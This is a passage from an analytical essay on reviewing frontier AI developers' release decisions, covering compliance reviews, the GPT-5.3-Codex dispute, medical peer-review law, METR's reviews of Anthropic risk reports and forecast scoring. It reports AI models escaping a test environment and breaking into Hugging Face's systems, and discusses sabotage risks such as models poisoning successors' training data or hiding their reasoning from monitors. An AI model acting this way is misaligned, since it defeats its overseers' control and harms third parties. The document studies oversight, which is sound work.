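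This duty suits many AI failures better than the business judgment rule does. When Anthropic's filters were off for contractors' chats for eleven months, perhaps nobody had decided anything. A reviewer could still ask whether anyone was responsible for checking that the filters were running, and whether a warning would have reached someone who could act on it.

This standard is easy to meet, though. Blue Bell's directors faced possible liability because they allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that had a mediocre system and read its reports would probably have won.

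### A list of questions for accounting judgments

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates company reporting, came close to adopting a process test for individual judgments. In 2007 it set up an advisory committee on financial reporting, known as CIFiR. Companies had complained that when an accounting rule left them a choice, the SEC or a court might second-guess that choice years later. That fear gave them a reason to ask for more detailed rules.

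In its August 2008 final report, CIFiR recommended that the SEC publish a statement of how it evaluates such judgments. The committee suggested that the SEC consider, among other factors, the facts reasonably available at the time, the alternatives the company considered, its reasons for choosing among them, the expertise it drew on, the reliability of its data and assumptions, its consistency in similar cases, and whether it spent enough time and effort on the question.

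The committee put a lot of weight on companies documenting the alternatives and their conclusions as they went along. A company without such a record would find it harder to explain afterwards why its judgment had been reasonable, though the missing record would not prove the judgment wrong. This seems about right for AI developers too. Engineers sometimes make good decisions in conversations that nobody writes up, but a reviewer can't give much credit for reasoning that first appears after an incident.

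People disagreed over whether companies that followed the steps should get a safe harbour, meaning legal protection from challenge. Supporters thought companies would exercise judgment honestly only if they knew they were protected. Critics feared that a company could go through the steps and then defend almost any number. The final report recommended only a policy statement that would guide the SEC without obliging it to accept a judgment, and the SEC never issued one. CIFiR therefore left a useful list of questions but no evidence of how they work in practice.

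### How a review of a safety framework would run

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes what a process review of an AI developer could look like. The review would be voluntary and would check whether a company follows its own framework. A separate kind of review would assess whether the framework is adequate.

No existing type of firm has all the skills needed for these reviews. The four largest accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR know the models but have not done compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest that an accounting firm could lead and bring in an evaluator as a subcontractor, although staff may then be unsure who is responsible for what.

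The evidence comes in four tiers. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will see the biology results before a release.

- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, would tell the reviewer who is responsible for keeping the promise.
- Procedural evidence, such as approval emails and internal reports, would establish when the results went out.
- Operational evidence, such as staff interviews and notes from meetings, could reveal whether anyone took the experts' answers seriously.
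- Technical evidence, such as test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests, would confirm that the experts saw the right score.

Each tier adds confidence, and the later ones generally also add cost and security risk. In the most modest review that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer sees only structural evidence, and the company only has to acknowledge publicly that a review took place. They think this is feasible for a first attempt. Such a review would be of little use for judging a release decision, because board minutes can show that a discussion happened but not whether it was serious.

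The reviewer also needs a way to grade the company's promises. The simplest is to grade each promise as written, either as pass or fail or on a scale such as compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. Alternatively, the company can translate each promise into controls before the review. For example, if it promised to keep a safety argument accurate after release, it might appoint two people to monitor the argument and review the threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls and records any that are missing.

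A more demanding method grades each process from one to five on how well established it is, with three often the target. A company that consults experts only some of the time would score lower than one that always does, a difference that a pass-or-fail review could easily miss. Homewood and colleagues think this method probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, because the company would have to define several levels for every process.

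A poor grade need not have any consequences, though a company can promise beforehand to hold back releases until it complies in certain key areas. Staff tend to behave better when they know a review is coming, which is a drawback for yearly reviews but an advantage for reviews just before a release.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework required against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer or sabotages the developer's work. Under California's SB 53, breaking the framework would also break the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance".

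The dispute is about one row of a table in which OpenAI lists the risks and safeguards for each level of ability. The safeguards for High cybersecurity include protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the risk column describes a model that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction.

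The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, so that High cybersecurity ability alone triggered the protections. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, agreed and wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, and wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both abilities.

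The plain text favours the Midas Project, but OpenAI's reading has some support. The column's heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", which suggests that a safeguard applies only where its risk exists. Another table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with High ability in any category. This provision fits OpenAI's reading, though it would not be redundant on the Midas Project's reading, because it would extend the requirement from cybersecurity to biology.

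The best evidence that the wording was unclear dates from before anyone had a stake in this model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 piece that was otherwise very critical of the company, concluded that High cybersecurity ability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards and called the relevant passages confusing. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi wrote that he had seen no credible argument for OpenAI's innocence. That goes too far, even if his reading of the safeguards column is the more natural one.

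On OpenAI's reading, the answer depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. Yet OpenAI also said the model's cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found that it was still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. These findings make it hard to treat the question as settled, though neither proves that the model could have run a whole attack alone.

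A process reviewer would notice that OpenAI handled the two uncertainties differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it treated a lack of evidence as enough reason to go without the safeguards. Zvi argues that the company should have been equally cautious about both. There may have been a good reason for the difference, and the reviewer would ask to see a written record of it.

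The framework commits OpenAI to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so a record should exist. If the group discussed the clause before the release, agreed on a meaning and then deliberately checked for autonomy, its process was respectable even if its reading was wrong. If somebody found the problem while drafting the system card, the interpretation looks much more like an excuse. OpenAI wrote only that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, which could be true in either case.

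Translating the framework into controls would have exposed the problem much earlier. Someone would have had to write either "safeguards in place for every model at High in cybersecurity" or "safeguards in place for every such model that also has long-range autonomy". OpenAI might have picked the more lenient version, but in 2025 it would have made that choice before it had a finished model that would benefit from it.

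### What happened afterwards

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 no court or regulator had publicly ruled on the allegation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had warned that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In this case an outside group raised the concern, helped by OpenAI's candid disclosures in its system card.

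The argument returned in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), the founder of the Midas Project argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The attack involved later models, so it is weak evidence about what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. But it weakens the same defence for that model's successors, because even on OpenAI's reading, a model with both abilities needs the safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was preparing another version of its framework.

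A second allegation should be easier to settle because it concerns missing documents. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so. People could still argue about whether a given document counts as one of those assessments.

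In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* resembles an oversight case in some respects. It alleges that for weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A court can test these claims about monitoring against logs and messages from the time. The complaint also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", a claim that is easier to make in hindsight than it would have been in June. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations.

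### The biology test under process review

CIFiR's questions work well on the invented biology test, particularly in the version where the chief executive refuses a rerun. A strict compliance review would pass that version.

| CIFiR's factor | What the reviewer would find |
|---|---|
| Facts reasonably available | The model ran out of time on a third of the questions, and a rerun would have taken two days |
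| Alternatives considered | Release now or rerun first, but perhaps not treating the model as over the threshold until the rerun |
| Reasons for the choice | A competitor's launch, which has no bearing on what the model can do |
| Expert input | Five outside experts, two of whom thought the test understated the model |
| Reliability of the data | A score of 62 from a test that the model could not finish |
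| Consistency | Whether the developer had rerun unfinished tests of earlier models |
| Time and effort | The chief executive read the memo but would not wait two days |

The reviewer can see what went wrong without knowing the model's true ability. If every question carried equal weight and the unfinished ones scored zero, the model earned 62 of the roughly 67 points it had time to attempt. With more time it could have scored as high as 95, above the threshold of 70. The developer could easily have obtained the missing information, which could have reversed the decision, but chose not to. By the same criteria, the reviewer would clear the developer whose memo arrived late, since its chief executive had already heard the objections and ordered the rerun.

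Delaware's courts might well forgive the refusal. Trans Union's directors did not know how little they knew, but this chief executive read the memo and knowingly took a risk to beat a competitor. The business judgment rule protects that kind of choice. A process duty that covers public safety would have to be stricter and require a developer to fill some gaps in its knowledge before going ahead.

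### Vague promises and careful files

Compliance reviews, like the state laws, favour a developer that promises little. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews of vague commitments could become box-ticking, so they propose that companies replace optional language with conditions. For example, a company would state what triggers a consultation with outside experts instead of writing that it "may" consult them. A reviewer could also report that a promise is too vague to grade, which would be more honest than passing it.

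Neither remedy gives a developer much reason to be specific. Zvi notes that enforcing SB 53 against OpenAI would punish it for making good commitments and being open about not meeting them.

The oversight cases suggest a better answer. Blue Bell's directors could not defend themselves by saying they had never promised to discuss food safety. Similarly, a law could require a few steps before every release, whatever the developer's framework contains, so that a developer could not avoid them by promising less. The developer might have to record the strongest objection, state what result would have changed its mind, and explain why it did not collect evidence it could easily have obtained.

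A harder objection is that a company can do all this and still decide recklessly. A developer might estimate a one-in-twenty chance that its model will enable a mass-casualty attack within a year, consult excellent experts, record every dissent, consider three alternatives, and then release the model because it judges the revenue worth the risk. A reviewer who checked only the process would find nothing missing from the file, even though the decision was appalling.

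A partial reply is that executives may hesitate to sign a page with that number on it, and if they do sign, the page is strong evidence against them. But lawyers know this too. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review showing that a company knew of a danger and did not respond could help to prove negligence later. That gives the company a reason to keep the number out of the file. Whether reviewers can find the real reasons elsewhere is a separate problem.

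Even Delaware courts do not rely on process alone. In *Citigroup*, the court let one claim over the chief executive's multimillion-dollar departure package continue because the package might have been so one-sided that it amounted to waste. CIFiR likewise asked whether a company's assumptions were appropriate, as well as whether they were written down. A workable process review of AI developers would need a similar backstop for decisions that no reasonable developer could have made. Accepting a one-in-twenty chance of mass death would clearly be such a decision. To apply the backstop to a biology score of 62 and a set of filters, the reviewer would have to know enough about both to say what a reasonable developer would have done.

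## The case for having qualified peers judge the decision again

A developer can document a decision thoroughly and still get it wrong. Suppose the invented developer sets its biology threshold at 70 because a group of virologists averaged 70 on the test. It explains the choice in a ten-page memo, two senior scientists approve it, and the chief executive reads every page. But each virologist answered only the questions closest to their own research, while the model was tested on all of them. The virologists might have averaged 50 on the whole test, so a model that scores 62, below the threshold, may already outperform most of them.

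A process reviewer would find nothing missing from that file, but another virologist might spot the error within an hour. Supporters of substantive review argue that only someone qualified to make the decision can reliably catch this kind of mistake. They want peers to review the evidence the developer had and make the judgment again. Peers could also clear a developer that decided well but kept poor notes.

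### How doctors review a colleague's case

Hospitals have reviewed doctors' decisions this way for decades. They first have to choose which cases to review. National guidance from 2017 tells English hospitals to review certain deaths, including any where family or staff had concerns about the care and any after a planned operation that the patient was expected to survive. It also asks for a sample of other deaths, which may reveal poor care that nobody complained about.

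Researchers who want a broader picture screen records in bulk. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, trained screeners checked about 30,000 records from New York hospitals for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Two doctors then independently read each record that had at least one. An AI regulator could combine these methods by reviewing every release that led to an incident or divided the developer's experts, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample would sometimes catch a developer that had made a bad decision but avoided an incident by luck.

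The reviewer then reads the record. Many English hospitals use Structured Judgement Review, in which a trained clinician divides the patient's stay into phases, such as the first 24 hours, later care and any operation. For each phase, the reviewer writes a short, explicit judgment, for instance that antibiotics started four hours late despite clear signs of infection, and gives a score from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The reviewer also scores the care overall, and a poor overall score leads to a second review. Scoring each phase separately makes the reviewer less likely to overlook poor care on the first night because a later operation was done very well.

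Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs grade care by comparing it with what other clinicians would have done. Level 1 means that most experienced, competent clinicians would have managed the case similarly, level 2 that they might have managed it differently, and level 3 that they would have managed it differently. A peer proposes a level, and a committee makes the final decision. If the level may be 2 or 3, the clinician gets a chance to respond before the committee decides. The definitions of the levels don't mention whether the patient recovered, although reviewers who know the outcome may find it hard to ignore.

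Both methods rely on structured expert opinion, in which reviewers use their own knowledge to answer set questions on a form. The alternative is to check the record against explicit criteria written in advance, such as whether a patient with a heart attack received aspirin on arrival. A nurse can check that without a cardiologist, and two nurses will usually get the same answer. But a doctor can meet every criterion for treating a heart attack when the patient has a different condition. Expert reviewers can catch the wrong diagnosis, though they agree with each other somewhat less often.

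For the biology test, explicit criteria might include whether the developer gave the model enough time and how it counted refusals. An expert would also ask whether the questions had much to do with making a weapon. Both kinds of check are worth having, and the explicit criteria could come first because they take less work to apply.

Medical reviewers have an advantage over AI reviewers. Thousands of doctors treat pneumonia every week and know roughly what their colleagues do, whereas very few people have ever decided whether to release a model that is close to a threshold for catastrophic risk.

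### What counts as a reasonable range of opinion

Even experienced doctors disagree, so courts have had to decide when a doctor who follows a minority view is negligent. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others thought them too dangerous. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital.

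By itself, this test lets a profession set its own standard. The House of Lords limited it in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a two-year-old boy with breathing trouble. A doctor failed to come when a nurse called, and the boy later suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The hospital admitted that she should have come, but argued that even if she had, she would not have put a tube into his airway, and that this would have been acceptable. Five experts disagreed with the hospital and three supported it.

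The Lords considered the experts' reasoning rather than their number. They held that a court can reject a body of expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis, and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. They expected judges to reject such opinion only rarely. The three experts had good reasons, since the procedure carried its own risks and the boy had seemed well between attacks, and the hospital won.

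A "responsible body of opinion" is harder to define among a handful of AI developers. A small group may still qualify. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the English Court of Appeal accepted a body of 11 specialist surgeons in a field of more than a thousand. But those surgeons did not all lose money if they waited. AI companies compete to release first, and if they all skipped reruns before a launch, the *Bolam* test on its own would make that acceptable.

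*Bolitho* gives a reviewer grounds to object, and American law goes further. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned them of. The owners argued that few tugs carried reliable radios, but the court held them liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

A regulator could also widen the body of opinion to include independent evaluators, government testers, and academic biologists and security researchers. That brings in people with no stake in the release, but also people who have never had to make such a decision. Some may think nobody should build these models at all, and they would find every release unreasonable. The regulator can apply the *Bolitho* test to these experts too, by asking whether each has weighed the benefits as well as the risks of the particular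 release.

On the original facts of the biology test, three of the five outside experts thought the score of 62 was fair. Their support might be enough to protect the developer under *Bolam*, but under *Bolitho* a reviewer would ask what the three knew. If nobody had told them that the model ran out of time on a third of the questions, their opinion would carry little weight.

### When the reviewers are competitors

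The people best qualified to review an AI developer often work for its rivals. Medicine has the same problem in small towns, and the US Supreme Court considered an ugly example in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988).

Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, a town of about 10,000 people with one hospital. Most of the hospital's doctors belonged to a private clinic. Patrick turned down a partnership in the clinic and opened a competing practice. The clinic's doctors mostly stopped referring patients to him, then criticised his care. In 1981, at the request of a clinic surgeon, the executive committee of the hospital's medical staff began a review that could have ended his right to work there. Patrick resigned before it finished and sued under competition law.

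A jury awarded him $650,000 on those claims, which the trial court tripled as the law requires. An appeals court found substantial evidence that the reviewers had acted in bad faith, but it threw out the award because it regarded peer review as state policy and therefore exempt from competition law. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in Patrick's favor. It held that the exemption applies only if the state actively supervises the private decisions, and that Oregon had no official who could overturn an unfair one.

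Congress had already passed a law in 1986 that protects medical reviewers from most damages claims if they reasonably believe they are improving care, make a reasonable effort to find the facts, and give the doctor a fair hearing. Those who decide at the hearing must not compete directly with the doctor. An AI law could easily copy this rule. It could also let a regulator overturn a bad review, which would have helped Patrick.

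Rivals can also be too lenient, because a company that expects a competitor to review its next release has a good reason to be generous when reviewing that competitor's. A rival that reviews a release properly would also learn how the other company trains its models, which no developer would willingly allow. These problems suggest using reviewers who understand the technology but don't sell it.

### What METR's first review of Anthropic found

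The closest existing example is METR, a non-profit that has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the fullest public account of how such a review works.

Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

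METR received a draft on August 20, 2025. It saw the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic team's critique of it, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed an earlier threshold for autonomy. It then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny.

Some of the assumptions concerned the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic checks that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but finding none is much less reassuring if training has discouraged the model from writing them down. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

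This is good evidence for substantive review. Anthropic had written a long, careful document and had its own staff criticise it, but the error remained until an outside specialist asked about it. A reviewer who checked only for an internal critique and the right signatures would have approved the draft.

METR then graded Anthropic's claims on whether the evidence was clear and complete, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself agreed. Of the 16 claims in its tables, METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals almost by instinct, without reasoning about them in writing, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR considered this possibility unlikely and still rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage low.

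Some of the checks were limited. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to see whether they would give the same ones, but managed to interview only one. That person's account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown.

Anthropic redacted relatively little from the public report, mainly details of how it trains its models and how they differ from one another. METR compared the public and unredacted versions and found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

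### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

An early draft of METR's pilot review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed its report in the meantime. The fixes improved the report, but they make Anthropic's original judgment harder to assess because readers mostly see the corrected version.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about the Opus 4.6 model, found most of the evidence clearly presented and called for more analysis in places. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of that report, with an appendix on the differences. When Anthropic revised another report after criticism, METR (2026) again published two reviews and recommended the one covering the version it had first received.

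That second report was Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It relied heavily on the survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answers, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies to such surveys. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, more than 6 percent of the total, as a "no".

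METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

A reviewer of past judgments has to assess the report's reasoning separately from its conclusion. Later evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic gets no credit for that evidence because it did not have it when it wrote the report. A reviewer who gave only one overall grade would either pass a badly argued report or reject a correct conclusion.

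METR has not always had such good access. For its September evaluation of the Mythos 5.1 model, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests itself. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal report, and they called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the same assessment. Claude has relevant expertise but an obvious conflict of interest.

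### Whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed

METR warned in its May review that Anthropic was overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. By August this was the main question, because doubling the rate of AI progress would meet Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

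METR read that version as part of a much larger investigation. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa notes that it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

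The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. If scores rise by 10 points one year and 20 the next, the pace of progress has doubled. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

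When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It ruled out a faster increase in computing power as the explanation. One Anthropic researcher said AI had made it possible to try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but a researcher who can write an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it. Brinsa reports that METR treated the estimates as very loose evidence.

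Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times its old level, though the uncertainty is far larger than the difference between 1.8 and 2.

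METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did this work on the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

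The August report understated the acceleration, but METR's evidence doesn't show that the report's central claim was false. A speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, and METR's best estimate was for October, when Anthropic had newer models. A better criticism, which only someone who had seen both versions could make, is that the public version sounded more certain than the private one. A reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" would be unlikely to guess that Anthropic found it plausible it had already passed that point.

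### The redactions and Anthropic's response

Readers cannot check much of METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

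Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) inferred in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the published numbers. It may have, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it. A second group of experts might interpret the evidence differently, but no second group can currently examine it.

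Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to an Associated Press story cited by Brinsa. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to tell by how much. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

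On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Because its policy also counts an expected doubling, Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August judgment was wrong. The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced this, but Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

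### Three possible findings on the biology test

METR's verdict on the July models could not be recorded as simply "right" or "wrong". A reviewer of the biology test would often need a third finding, that the judgment was within the reasonable range.

Suppose the reviewer of the invented model can run the test again. The reviewer gives the model more time, tries several ways of prompting it, and scores the results twice, counting refusals as wrong answers and then as right ones. If every sensible method produces a score between 58 and 66, the developer was right that the model was below 70. If the scores all fall between 74 and 82, the developer was wrong, and the reviewer can then ask whether it should have known.

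The result is awkward when the range includes the threshold, as 60 to 74 does when the threshold is 70. The developer's conclusion that the model was below 70 was then reasonable, but this doesn't make the release reasonable, because a developer that knows the true score could be 74 can still prepare for that possibility.

The reviewer should therefore ask whether the filters would have been good enough for a model that scored 74. If so, the release was reasonable whichever evaluators were correct. If the filters were adequate only for a model that scored 62, the developer was relying on the favourable end of its own uncertainty range and would need a good reason for doing so, such as evidence that a flawed prompting method produced the higher scores.

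In the version where the chief executive refuses a rerun, the reviewer needs to grade the conclusion and its support separately. If the reviewer reruns the test and gets 63, the chief executive was right about the model but had no adequate basis for the belief, much as METR found with Anthropic's staff survey. If the rerun gives 80, both the conclusion and its support were poor. A regulator might reasonably treat the refusal as equally serious in both cases, because the chief executive knew the same facts, and use the new score only to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards now.

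A reviewer who examined the substance again would also catch the mistake about the virologists. The reviewer would ask how the virologists took the test, have a few of them answer all of it, and find that 70 was too high, which retesting the model would not have revealed.

### Whether reviewers only substitute their own tolerance for risk

Critics of substantive review object that its findings depend on how cautious the reviewer is. A developer with an unusually cautious reviewer could fail without having made any mistake.

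This confuses, at least in part, how likely the filters are to fail with how much risk is acceptable. The first is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it precisely, while the second depends on values. METR's main findings about Anthropic are mostly factual: a miscounted survey answer, a wrong assumption about training, and a speed-up that may have been closer to a factor of two than the public wording suggested. An expert with a high tolerance for risk could have reached all of these findings.

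METR did not simply confirm what it already believed. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before investigating. In both the pilot and the November review, METR criticised Anthropic's arguments but agreed that the risk was low.

A reviewer can also hold a developer to its own stated risk tolerance. If the developer's framework accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe and the evidence supports a figure nearer 1 in 1,000, the reviewer can report that the developer exceeded its limit without judging the limit. But most frameworks contain no such number. OpenAI, for example, requires that risks be "sufficiently minimized". A reviewer must supply some standard to decide whether they were, and the critics are right that it could easily be the reviewer's own.

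In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not warned a diabetic woman of a 9 to 10 percent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that other doctors' practice could not determine what she should have been told, because the patient was entitled to decide which risks to accept. Patients therefore choose among the reasonable treatments, though doctors still judge questions of medical skill.

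By the same reasoning, AI experts are well placed to judge whether a test was sound or a filter was likely to work, but neither they nor the developer has a special right to decide how much danger the public should accept. A legislature could set that limit, or at least require each developer to state one in advance. Until a legislature does, a reviewer should report the estimated risk separately from any opinion on whether the risk was worth taking.

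Expertise alone won't resolve some disagreements about facts. If the developer puts the chance of serious misuse at 1 in 1,000 and the reviewer puts it at 1 in 50, both may be honest and well informed, and a regulator has little reason to prefer the reviewer's figure unless the reviewer has made more accurate estimates in the past. In its pilot review, METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, and reviewers could make such predictions too.

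## The case for scoring predictions against what happened

When a developer and a reviewer disagree about how likely something is, a regulator can check which of them has predicted better in the past. One outcome is weak evidence about a judgment, because unlikely things sometimes happen to people who judged well, but a long run of outcomes is much stronger evidence. Suppose a developer estimates that each of its ten safeguards has a 5 percent chance of failing within three months. If one fails, the developer may have been unlucky, but if three fail, it was probably too confident, because three or more would fail only about 1 percent of the time if the estimates were right.

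Supporters of scoring would judge developers mainly on how well their past predictions matched what happened, so careful paperwork wouldn't improve a developer's score. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the model as well as the developer's staff do, or share anyone's tolerance for risk. A developer can dispute an expert's opinion for months, but it can't easily dispute its own written forecast and a result measured in a way both sides agreed on beforehand.

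### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated developer gives events a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them happen. But a developer can be well calibrated without knowing which of its safeguards are weak. If it knows that three in ten fail, it can give each one a 30 percent chance of failing and be perfectly calibrated.

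The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, penalises both faults. For each forecast, the scorer squares the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), then averages the squares across all forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

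Suppose three developers each make forecasts for ten safeguards, three of which fail.

| Stated chance of failure | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for the three that fail, 10% for the other seven | (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 | 0.019 |
| 30% for all ten | (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 | 0.210 |
| 5% for all ten | (3 × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05²) ÷ 10 | 0.273 |

The third developer would have scored better by answering 50 percent every time. It knew as much as the second about which safeguards were weak, so the whole difference between their scores comes from its overconfidence.

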